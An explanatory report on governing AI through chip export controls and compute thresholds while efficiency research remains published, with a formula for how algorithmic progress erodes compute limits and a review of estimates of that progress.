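# Publishing algorithmic efficiency advances while controlling AI through hardware

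## Why chips are controlled and research is published

Governments that want to influence who builds advanced AI have focused mainly on hardware. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and several jurisdictions attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Meanwhile, research on getting more out of each chip has stayed largely open. Companies and universities publish new training methods, often with working code, and anyone who has chips can use them. Each published improvement lets developers get more capability from the same hardware, so a fixed limit on hardware becomes less effective at limiting capability.

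### Compute and efficiency

Compute is the computation used to train or run an AI system and, by extension, the chips that supply it. Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of numerical parameters. Training adjusts the parameters step by step until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is an arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training a network with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

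Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields per unit of compute. The mixture of experts is an example that is easy to quantify. An ordinary network uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture of experts splits part of the network into separate blocks, called experts, and adds a small router that sends each token to only one or a few of them. If the network above uses 20 billion of its 100 billion parameters for each token, the rule of thumb gives 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the original figure.

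The efficiency gain is smaller than five, however, because a network that uses a fifth of its parameters at a time is usually somewhat weaker than one of the same size that uses them all. An efficiency gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to reach the same capability, so the fair comparison is with an ordinary network that performs equally well. Google researchers made such a comparison in 2021 with the Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts. They held the compute per token fixed, added experts, and reached the quality of a standard model up to seven times faster on the same hardware.

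A finished model costs almost nothing to copy. Anyone may download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, so its users don't pay to train it. They need only enough chips to run or adapt it.

### The case for governing compute

The fullest argument for acting on hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a group drawn from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities. They start from the three technical inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and compute, and ask which of them a government could control. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and one person's use of them leaves no less for anyone else. Chips differ in four respects:

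- They are detectable. A large training run can take thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a great deal of power.
- They are excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a physical object.
- They are quantifiable: an inspector can count them and work out how much computation they can do.
- They come from a concentrated supply chain, in which a few companies dominate several of the key steps.

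The group argues that these properties could let governments see who is training large models, steer resources toward beneficial projects and enforce rules against reckless ones. Its examples include an international registry of AI chips, reporting of large training runs by cloud providers, and physical limits on how many chips can work together. The coauthors disagree considerably about which of these would be desirable.

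Chips have proved less excludable in practice than on paper, since a company can rent them in another country without importing any. It is harder still to show that controlling hardware controls capability. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic and hardware progress first among the problems of feasibility, followed by narrow models that are dangerous at small scale, and they recommend that governments periodically revisit which technologies they control. They also admit that their focus on deep learning, an unusually compute-hungry branch of AI, biases the analysis toward finding compute important. One of their own examples is an advance that did not depend on having more compute. The Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, made it possible to get much more capability from the same compute and data, and its inventors had about as much of both as earlier researchers,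 so no control on chips would have stopped them.

### The supply chain

A hardware chokepoint is a stage in the chip supply chain with so few suppliers that governments can control what passes through it. Four chokepoints matter most for AI.

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Very few manufacturers can use them to make leading-edge chips. The largest, TSMC in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's main AI chips. These chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor to keep it supplied with data. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Nvidia leads in chip design, ahead of AMD and companies such as Google that design chips for their own use. China also has chip designers, notably Huawei,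 but their chips have had to be made without the best lithography machines.

Most of these stages take place outside the United States, but nearly all of them use American tools and software. The US government uses its foreign direct product rules to claim authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

Governments use two instruments to control AI through compute. Export controls deny chips to particular countries or companies. Compute thresholds leave developers free to buy any hardware they like, but impose legal duties or prohibitions above a set amount of training compute. Lawmakers in the European Union and California, among others, have adopted such thresholds. Better algorithms weaken both instruments. They let a company under export controls get more out of the chips it already has. They also let developers reach the capabilities lawmakers meant to regulate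 with less compute than the threshold, so the legal duties no longer apply, an effect called threshold erosion.

### US chip controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022. It widened them a year later to close loopholes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* cited press reports that updates would follow at least once a year, which has been about right. The next large update, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), extended US authority over goods made abroad and added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

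In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system, sorted countries into tiers, and added controls on the weights of certain models. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In the same announcement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls.

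US policy on direct sales to China changed direction more than once. The administration halted AI chip exports there in April 2025, then told Nvidia three months later that it could resume shipping the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the US limits, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents. Exporters must certify, among other things, that their total shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what they have shipped to customers in the United States.

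BIS later approved licenses for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Far fewer seem to have arrived. The Chinese government wants its companies to depend less on American technology and has restricted H200 imports. Around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping them, without explaining why. For now, both Chinese and American policy limit the supply of H200s, so it is hard to infer the effect of the US rules from the number of chips in Chinese data centers.

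The newest US rule took effect on November 19, 2026 and deals with rented computation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

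An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. TPP measures computing speed and training FLOP count the operations in a whole run, but one can be roughly converted to the other. Running at 40 percent of peak speed for three months, 760 H200s would perform a little over 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than enough to train the mixture of experts described above, but well short of what the ordinary 100-billion-parameter network would need.

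The January and November rules leave the following position in December 2026:

| Transaction | US position |
|---|---|
| H200-class or weaker chips, from the United States to users in China | Case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
| Stronger chips, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, to China | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced AI chips to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China | Presumption of denial |
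| Advanced AI chips for data centers, in any country, that supply Chinese-headquartered companies above the TPP line | License required |
| Advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | License required, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers |

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders intend to attach three export-control bills to the annual defense bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would remove officials' current discretion to set aside the presumption against sales. It had not become law by December 4.

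### Why the research is open

None of this applies to published papers, because US export law does not cover published research. The November rule even loosened control over intangible goods by formally rescinding most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control-list entry for model weights.

AI researchers were publishing their work openly before the chip controls existed. The practice came from university computer science, where researchers earn credit by publishing first and employers judge candidates largely by their papers. When technology companies began hiring these researchers in large numbers in the 2010s, they found that a ban on publishing made hiring harder, because a scientist who cannot publish loses standing among colleagues and has little to show the next employer. Apple, which had kept its AI work secret, began letting its researchers publish in 2016, in part to compete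 for staff.

Publication also lets other researchers check results. Many methods that seem to improve efficiency on a small model help less on a larger one, or show no advantage once someone tunes the older method with equal care. Other groups can discover this only if they know exactly what the inventors did, and preferably have the code. Developers also benefit from sharing their tools. Most of the field builds its models in PyTorch, a free software library that came out of Meta. Outside engineers repair and extend it, and new employees arrive already knowing how to use it.

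Safety research also benefits from this openness. People outside the leading companies learn from papers how developers build models, and they use open-weight models to study what goes on inside them, which requires access to the parameters. Openness helps competition too, since a university group or a start-up can begin from the best published methods instead of rediscovering them. A rule against publishing efficiency research would therefore hinder both safety research and competition, even if everyone obeyed it.

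AI research has never been completely open, and the leading companies now share less of it than they once did. In 2023, OpenAI withheld the size, design and training compute of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Such decisions slow the spread of some methods, but each company makes them for its own reasons, and another company may publish the same method a few months later.

### An absolute limit and a relative lead

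Whether hardware controls can remain effective while research is published openly depends on their purpose. One possible purpose is to set an absolute limit by preventing anyone from reaching a given dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Another is to maintain a relative lead by keeping one group of developers ahead of another, whatever level both reach.

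US officials have pursued both an absolute limit on others' AI capabilities and a lead over them, often without separating the two goals. The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to an absolute limit. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* lists keeping advanced AI away from malicious actors as one of the rule's aims. In the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security seeks to maintain "technological superiority" and ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. The cap on shipments is also relative, since it is set at half of the American volume and rises as American purchases rise. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the November rule as a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce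 Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026).

Suppose a government limits the compute that certain actors can obtain, or imposes requirements on training runs above a certain size, but leaves efficiency research unrestricted. This combination is stable for a given aim if the rule keeps serving that aim as published methods improve, or if the government can tighten the rule fast enough to make up for the improvements.

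Whether publishing efficiency advances undermines chip controls may depend on whether the controls aim to preserve a lead or to deny a capability. Suppose a leading developer has 100,000 chips and export controls limit a follower to 10,000. Someone publishes a method that halves the training compute needed for any capability, and both developers adopt it. The follower can now train what used to take 20,000 chips, and the leader what used to take 200,000. To a first approximation, an official who wants to preserve the lead has lost nothing, because the ratio is still ten to one. But the follower can now reach a capability that used to take 15,000 chips, and an official who wanted to keep everyone from that capability would have to cut the follower's supply to below 7,500 chips to restore the limit.

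## What efficiency gains do to a limit on compute, in theory

In the example above, a single published method halved the compute that a capability needed. New methods keep lowering this requirement, so a fixed limit on chips works only until the permitted chips can meet it. Simple algebra gives the date when this happens. It also shows how much time a government gains by cutting an actor's chips, compared with delaying the publication of new methods.

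### How long a limit lasts

Suppose that training a model with a certain capability takes C FLOP today, and that better methods divide this requirement by g every year. Researchers call the fall catch-up progress when it concerns a capability that some developer has already reached. After one year the capability needs C/g FLOP, after two years C/g², and after t years C/gᵗ. An actor whose chips can supply at most L FLOP for a training run can reach the capability once the requirement has come down to L. Setting C/gᵗ equal to L and solving for t gives

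t = ln(C/L) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, making a limit ten times stricter adds a fixed number of years to its life and does not multiply it by ten.

Take an actor with sixteen Nvidia H100s, which compute as fast as the H200 but have less memory. They fit in two standard servers, and one draft treaty would leave clusters of up to about this size unmonitored. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) equates five H100s with 5,000 trillion operations per second, or 10¹⁵ each. At 40 percent of that speed, sixteen of them supply about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP is then out of reach by a factor of 500. The logarithm of 500 is 6.2 and that of 3 is 1.1, so if the requirement falls threefold a year, the capability comes within reach after about 5.7 years. (A year-long run that starts then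 finishes a year later.)

Estimates of g vary widely. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, cites a range from 3 to 60. The research group Epoch AI gives several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, while 16 is the median in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The choice matters a great deal:

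| | g = 3 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen H100s are enough after | 5.7 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| One H100 is enough after | 8.2 years | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Extra time from a tenfold cut in chips | 2.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| Cut in chips that buys one extra year | 3-fold | 16-fold | 60-fold |

A limit on compute can restrict almost nothing once a single chip is enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if, for example, one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

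Long before that, according to Barnett, the falling requirement creates two problems. The first is that developers using monitored data centers can train the dangerous model without reaching the threshold, which lawmakers can address by lowering it. The second is that actors can train the model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. This second problem is much harder to address, because inspectors have to find more and smaller groups of chips each year. Scher and Thiergart (2024) calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that at g = 3, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. They also estimate that a data center with 5,000 H100s draws around 6 megawatts, probably too little to reveal a hidden site.

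### What tighter limits and later publication buy

Dividing an actor's chips by k multiplies C/L by k, which delays the capability by ln(k)/ln(g) years. A tenfold cut delays it by about 2.1 years at g = 3 and 0.8 years at g = 16. Each extra year of delay requires dividing the number of chips by g again. In the worked case with g = 3, a government that wanted the limit to last one year longer would have to allow five chips instead of sixteen. For two years longer it could allow only one chip, and for three years longer, less than one.

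Now suppose the government leaves the chips alone and delays publication, so that every new method stays secret for a year after its discovery. Suppose also that the restricted actor has no other way to learn of it. That actor always works with methods that are a year old, so it reaches the capability a year later, whatever g is. A threefold cut in chips would cause the same delay at g = 3, but at g = 16 it would take a sixteenfold cut. Delaying publication therefore looks better relative to cutting chips when progress is fast.

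In practice, a one-year delay in publication would gain less than a year, because some people find the same methods independently. If the restricted actor can produce half of the progress itself, the delay gains six months. If another group rediscovers and publishes each method after four months, the delay gains four months. It could gain more than a year only if secrecy also slowed discovery and so lowered g, for instance because inventors could no longer build on each other's results.

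*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a more detailed model of a follower that can do its own research. Each month, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap to the leader, and diffusion, which is what it picks up from the leader, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. Diffusion therefore slows as the follower catches up. Gan starts the follower six months behind and assumes it would take 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Both hold only if about four fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion.

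The same equations can be used to estimate the effect of perfect secrecy. In the simplest version of the model, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, removing all diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to about 29. But this result is very sensitive to the starting assumptions, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements. If the initial lead is eight months instead of six, the catch-up time without diffusion falls to 19 months, and if the lead is four months, it rises to 67. A publication rule would also remove only part of the diffusion, since knowledge also spreads through leaks and employees who change jobs.

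### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats g as constant, but researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a limit on compute might slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on the compute available for experiments. In that model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete also grows half as fast. A worldwide limit would then last longer than the formula suggests. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable, since it rules out AI systems that rapidly improve their own software without more hardware.

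*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by contrast, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. It takes a catalog of past innovations and counts how many of them could have been developed under caps of various sizes. The count shows whether the necessary experiments would have fitted under a cap, but it doesn't measure how much longer researchers would have needed with fewer experiments. The disagreement matters less for export controls against one country, because researchers elsewhere keep their chips and go on publishing, so the restricted country can benefit from almost the same g as before.

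The formula also applies each gain equally at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. If much of the progress depends on scale in this way, an actor with sixteen chips gains less than the average suggests. The compute required must also have a physical floor, because at g = 60 the formula would reduce 10²⁶ FLOP to a single operation in less than 15 years, which is absurd. It is unclear where the floor is, and it may be too low to help a limit on compute.

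Other simplifications make a limit look stronger than it is. The actor in the worked case never acquires another chip, but a real one might smuggle some in, pool clusters with others, or replace old chips with faster ones. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. An actor with a fixed budget instead of a fixed stock of chips would benefit from cheaper compute as well as better algorithms, and at g = 3 the 5.7 years would shrink to 4.6. Hardware growth matters even when research stops. In Gan's model of a pause that both sides observe, compute keeps doubling every six months, and the time a follower would need to catch up by cheating falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years.

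Finally, the formula covers only actors who train their own models, and not those who download or steal finished weights.

### The access effect and the performance effect

So far only the restricted actor has become more efficient. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, consider what happens when everyone does. They write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on training compute. The function f rises over time, because hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better. This has two effects:

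- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect: a given amount of spending buys higher performance, including for the actors who spend the most.

Suppose a dangerous capability appears above a certain level of performance. The largest developers reach that level first. As efficiency improves further, companies with moderate budgets reach it, and eventually individuals do. By then the largest developers are well beyond it. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors in compute usually reach new capabilities first and can keep their advantage while older capabilities spread.

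The erosion formula gives the length of that advantage. If the leader can supply M FLOP and the follower L, the follower reaches each capability ln(M/L)/ln(g) years after the leader. With ten times as many chips, the leader is 2.1 years ahead at g = 3 and 0.8 years ahead at g = 16. A lasting rise in the rate of progress therefore shortens the lead in time, even though the ratio of compute stays at ten to one. Efficiency research can therefore harm an official's effort to preserve a relative lead if it raises that rate. One extra method that both sides adopt changes neither the ratio of their compute nor the time between them.

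These conclusions assume that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone has equal access to efficiency gains, and that everyone uses only the models they train. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions in the longer version of the paper, from 2023. The largest developers have widened their lead by increasing their spending much faster than others and by keeping some methods private, so that those methods spread only through leaks or when someone else discovers them. Releasing a model's weights narrows the lead because it gives everyone the capability immediately.

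The lead also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the best-funded developer can hardly do better than anyone else. The leaders also do not always reach a dangerous capability first, because some narrow models could be dangerous without much compute. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. The sixteen H100s in the worked case could do that much computation in under five hours.

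### Governing the moving frontier

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that threshold erosion may not matter if the leaders stay ahead, even though old capabilities can then be reached with less compute than the limit. Their report is about a proposed security processor, attached to an AI chip, that could prove to outsiders how the owner is using the chip, or block forbidden uses. They argue that methods that make small models cheaper typically also improve the largest ones, so actors with the most compute will very likely remain the most capable. Those actors can use their better models to develop countermeasures, so a given capability poses less risk by the time it spreads. An international scheme would probably only have to govern the "ever-moving frontier" and would not need to defend a static limit on capabilities.

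Whether this works depends on how long the countermeasures take. If the leader has 100,000 H100s, then by the formula an actor with 16 gets the same capability about 8 years later at g = 3, 3.2 years later at g = 16, and 2.1 years later at g = 60. Against a state or large company with 10,000, the defenders have between seven months and two years. They have less time if the leader does not immediately notice what its model can do, which is quite possible, since developers have sometimes discovered capabilities only after release.

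In cybersecurity, a head start of a year or two could be valuable. The leader's model can search for flaws in widely used software, and its maintainers can repair them before weaker models can find them. A head start helps less in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A cure must also be tested, manufactured and distributed, which better models may not speed up much. Some defenses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, don't require a better model, but they have to be in place before the head start ends.

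The argument fails altogether for a model that nobody can control, because the leader can't use it for defense. Even if the leader recognizes the danger and refuses to deploy the model, the access effect lets more actors build one each year, and a single careless developer may be enough to cause harm. Pilz and colleagues think that oversight of compute and defensive uses of AI may both be inadequate for such capabilities. They suggest that governments prepare ways to restrict development, including moratoria on specific areas of research.

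Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing capacity could turn out to pose a serious threat to international security. In that case, they would rely on intelligence agencies and police, aided by AI, because recalling all the consumer chips already in circulation would be impractical.

Their reply does not apply to the regime that Barnett analyzes, which would prohibit everyone from training above a compute threshold. The largest developers could not use new methods to train bigger and better models, so much of the performance effect would disappear, while the access effect would continue. The leader would no longer pull ahead, and might not develop the countermeasures that Aarne and Petrie expect from it. Barnett therefore includes restrictions on research in the regime, and thinks some would likely be necessary for any restraint that lasts more than a few months. A government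 that has allowed too many chips can try to recover them, but a published method stays known, and Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

Governing a moving frontier is therefore reasonable if the aim is a relative lead, or if defenses improve faster than capabilities spread, but it is a poor substitute for an absolute limit on a capability that remains dangerous no matter who has it.

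### Openness and competition

Before governments had put any controls on AI chips, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) whether the world would benefit if developers published their algorithms, code and scientific ideas as promptly as they could. He thought it would in the short term, because more people could use the ideas. He was less sure how openness would affect the speed of research. Open publication spares researchers from duplicating each other's work, but forcing companies to share could reduce the profits that pay for research. He guessed that a single developer's decision to be more open would, on balance, speed up progress.

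His main concern was competition near the point where someone builds AI far more capable than people. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data. More of them will then be close to the frontier, and the leader will find it harder to slow down. Suppose making a finished system safe takes another six months. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and still be ahead. In a tight race, a developer that does it may lose the lead to a less careful one. The same applies to safety measures that make a system slower or less capable.

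If attack turns out to be easier than defense, a larger number of capable developers also increases the danger. Bostrom imagines a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to protect against. The more independent actors can make it, the more likely it is that one of them releases it, by accident or on purpose. But he also expects openness to help outside safety research and to make it less likely that a small group monopolizes the benefits of AI. He favors openness about safety methods and developers' goals, and is more worried about sharing code and scientific results.

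His analysis implies, though he did not say so, that openness gives a government that controls chips more influence over who leads, because open algorithms make compute a larger part of what separates one developer from another. Openness therefore makes chip controls better at preserving a relative lead, but worse at imposing an absolute limit. The first effect is smaller today than it would have been in 2017 because the leading companies now publish less.

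Bostrom also considered the possibility that publishing early does little harm, because the information would have spread anyway by the time the most dangerous systems arrive. A project could then start open and close later. This is less reassuring for a compute limit, because every gain that has already spread lowers the starting value of C. Closing later also requires someone to recognize the right moment to stop publishing.

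### Who gains from publishing

Individual developers decide whether to publish based on their own interests, not on what is best for the world. Publishing helps a project hire, brings it prestige, and lets its managers compare their work with outside standards. Bostrom mentions these benefits but leaves them out of his analysis. He suspects that the most capable young researchers, whom every laboratory wants to hire, have the strongest wish to demonstrate their skill.

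By the erosion formula, a method with an efficiency gain of e, published on top of the usual progress, makes a limit fail roughly ln(e)/ln(g) years sooner. At g = 3, a gain of 1.3 makes it fail about three months sooner. Everyone who relies on the limit shares that loss, and the publisher's share is tiny. Even a researcher who wants the limit to last has little reason to hold back alone. Withholding the paper means giving up the credit, and it protects the limit only until somebody else publishes the idea.

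Pilz and colleagues observe that the most advanced developers hold back efficiency gains partly to protect their profits. As a side effect, this secrecy protects a compute limit. Universities have no comparable profits to protect, and some companies benefit from sharing. Bostrom notes that a company can profit from giving an idea away if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. Companies that sell or rent out chips are in that position, since better methods make their hardware more useful to customers.

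Given these incentives, researchers will probably publish methods whose main effect is to bring a dangerous capability within reach of actors with few chips, unless a rule or agreement prevents it. The incentives don't show that researchers publish too much in general, because publishing also benefits people other than the publisher.

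## How fast the compute needed for a capability is falling

The worked case of the sixteen H100s uses published estimates for both its slowest rate, threefold a year, and its fastest, sixtyfold. Researchers can't observe the rate directly, so they infer it from existing models' release dates, test scores and training compute, which is often itself an estimate. Nearly all of them find rapid progress, but they disagree about how rapid, partly because the data are poor and partly because they measure different things.

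### The historical estimate

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They compared the loss of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so a lower loss means better predictions.

Later models had better methods, but they were also larger and had more training text, so a simple comparison of old and new would credit the methods with gains that came from scale. The regression separates the two with a scaling law, a formula for how the loss falls as a model grows. In simplified form it is

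L = A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants to be estimated. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues then let better methods act like extra parameters and extra text. They replaced N with N × e^(at) and D with D × e^(bt), where t is the time in years. Models of similar age but different size show how much scale helps, which fixes α and β. Models of similar size but different age show how much the passage of time helps, which fixes a and b. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year.

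The researchers' preferred estimate is that the compute needed for a capability halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall per year. The 95 percent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall per year. A later calculation with updated data gave the same central estimate but a much wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold per year.

The result is uncertain partly because scale and methods improved together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, it also implies a 22,000-fold gain, but no comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. A more damaging problem is that this kind of regression assumes all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, concedes in his 2026 review for Epoch AI that this is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the resulting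 bias could make the estimate too high or too low, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers estimates.

The study also covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length before answering. The estimate remains influential. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review written for governments, still takes its figure for algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study.

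### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Loss is a poor measure of whether a model can write software or solve a physics problem. Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are more informative, but models often get near-perfect scores on a new one within a year or two, so no single benchmark covers a long period. To compare models over a longer period, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits 179 models and 38 benchmarks to a common scale. It assumes that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one then make it possible to compare models tested on only one of them.

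To get from capability to efficiency, they used the equation

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods and data at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute would have taken e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much, so the requirement fell about sixfold a year.

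That result depends heavily on 12 Llama models. The estimate is fourfold using only the Llama 2 family and twentyfold using only the Llama 3.1 family, and Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Across the families, the plausible range is from no progress to fiftyfold.

They also tried a more direct method. They took a narrow band of capability, found the first model to reach it, and picked out each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models is the rate of progress. The median across bands was tenfold, but individual bands ranged from twofold to 400-fold. With so few models on each line, one unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would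 fall fivefold every month, or more than 200 million-fold in a year.

### Catch-up progress since 2023

Aaron Scher of MIRI thinks the direct method deserves more weight because it uses more models and fewer assumptions. He applied it to models from 2023 to 2025, measuring capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks, and drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. When he averages the lines, giving more weight to those he trusts most, it falls 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60.

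The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall about 40-fold in a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, and produces so many more tokens that it costs more to use than the old one.

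One critic objected that inefficient large models drive Scher's result. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 have a reputation for using enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. If such a model is the first to reach a threshold, the starting compute is too high, which exaggerates the improvement made by the next model. Grok 3 was the first to pass one of the thresholds, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it with far less estimated compute. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average dropped from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that they were not the main cause.

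Other biases are harder to remove. The index includes tasks such as using software tools, which developers in 2023 hardly trained for, so older models score lower than they might have with that training. Newer models may also have seen more of the test questions during training. Scher's overall estimate is therefore lower than 60, at a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. In December 2025, he and his critic each forecast how far the compute needed for one particular score would fall by the following September. Scher forecast a factor of 20 and the critic about 13, though the critic thought that this measure overstates real progress.

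In a review for Epoch AI, Ho estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls around tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. He still believes the rate is several-fold a year, because quite different methods support it. A simple comparison also supports it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold fall each year.

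| Estimate | Models covered | Annual fall in required compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, regression | 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, slope from Llama families | Mostly 2023–2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct method | Mostly 2023–2025 | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, regression on compute and date | Mostly 2023–2025 | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
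| MIRI, direct method, median | 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

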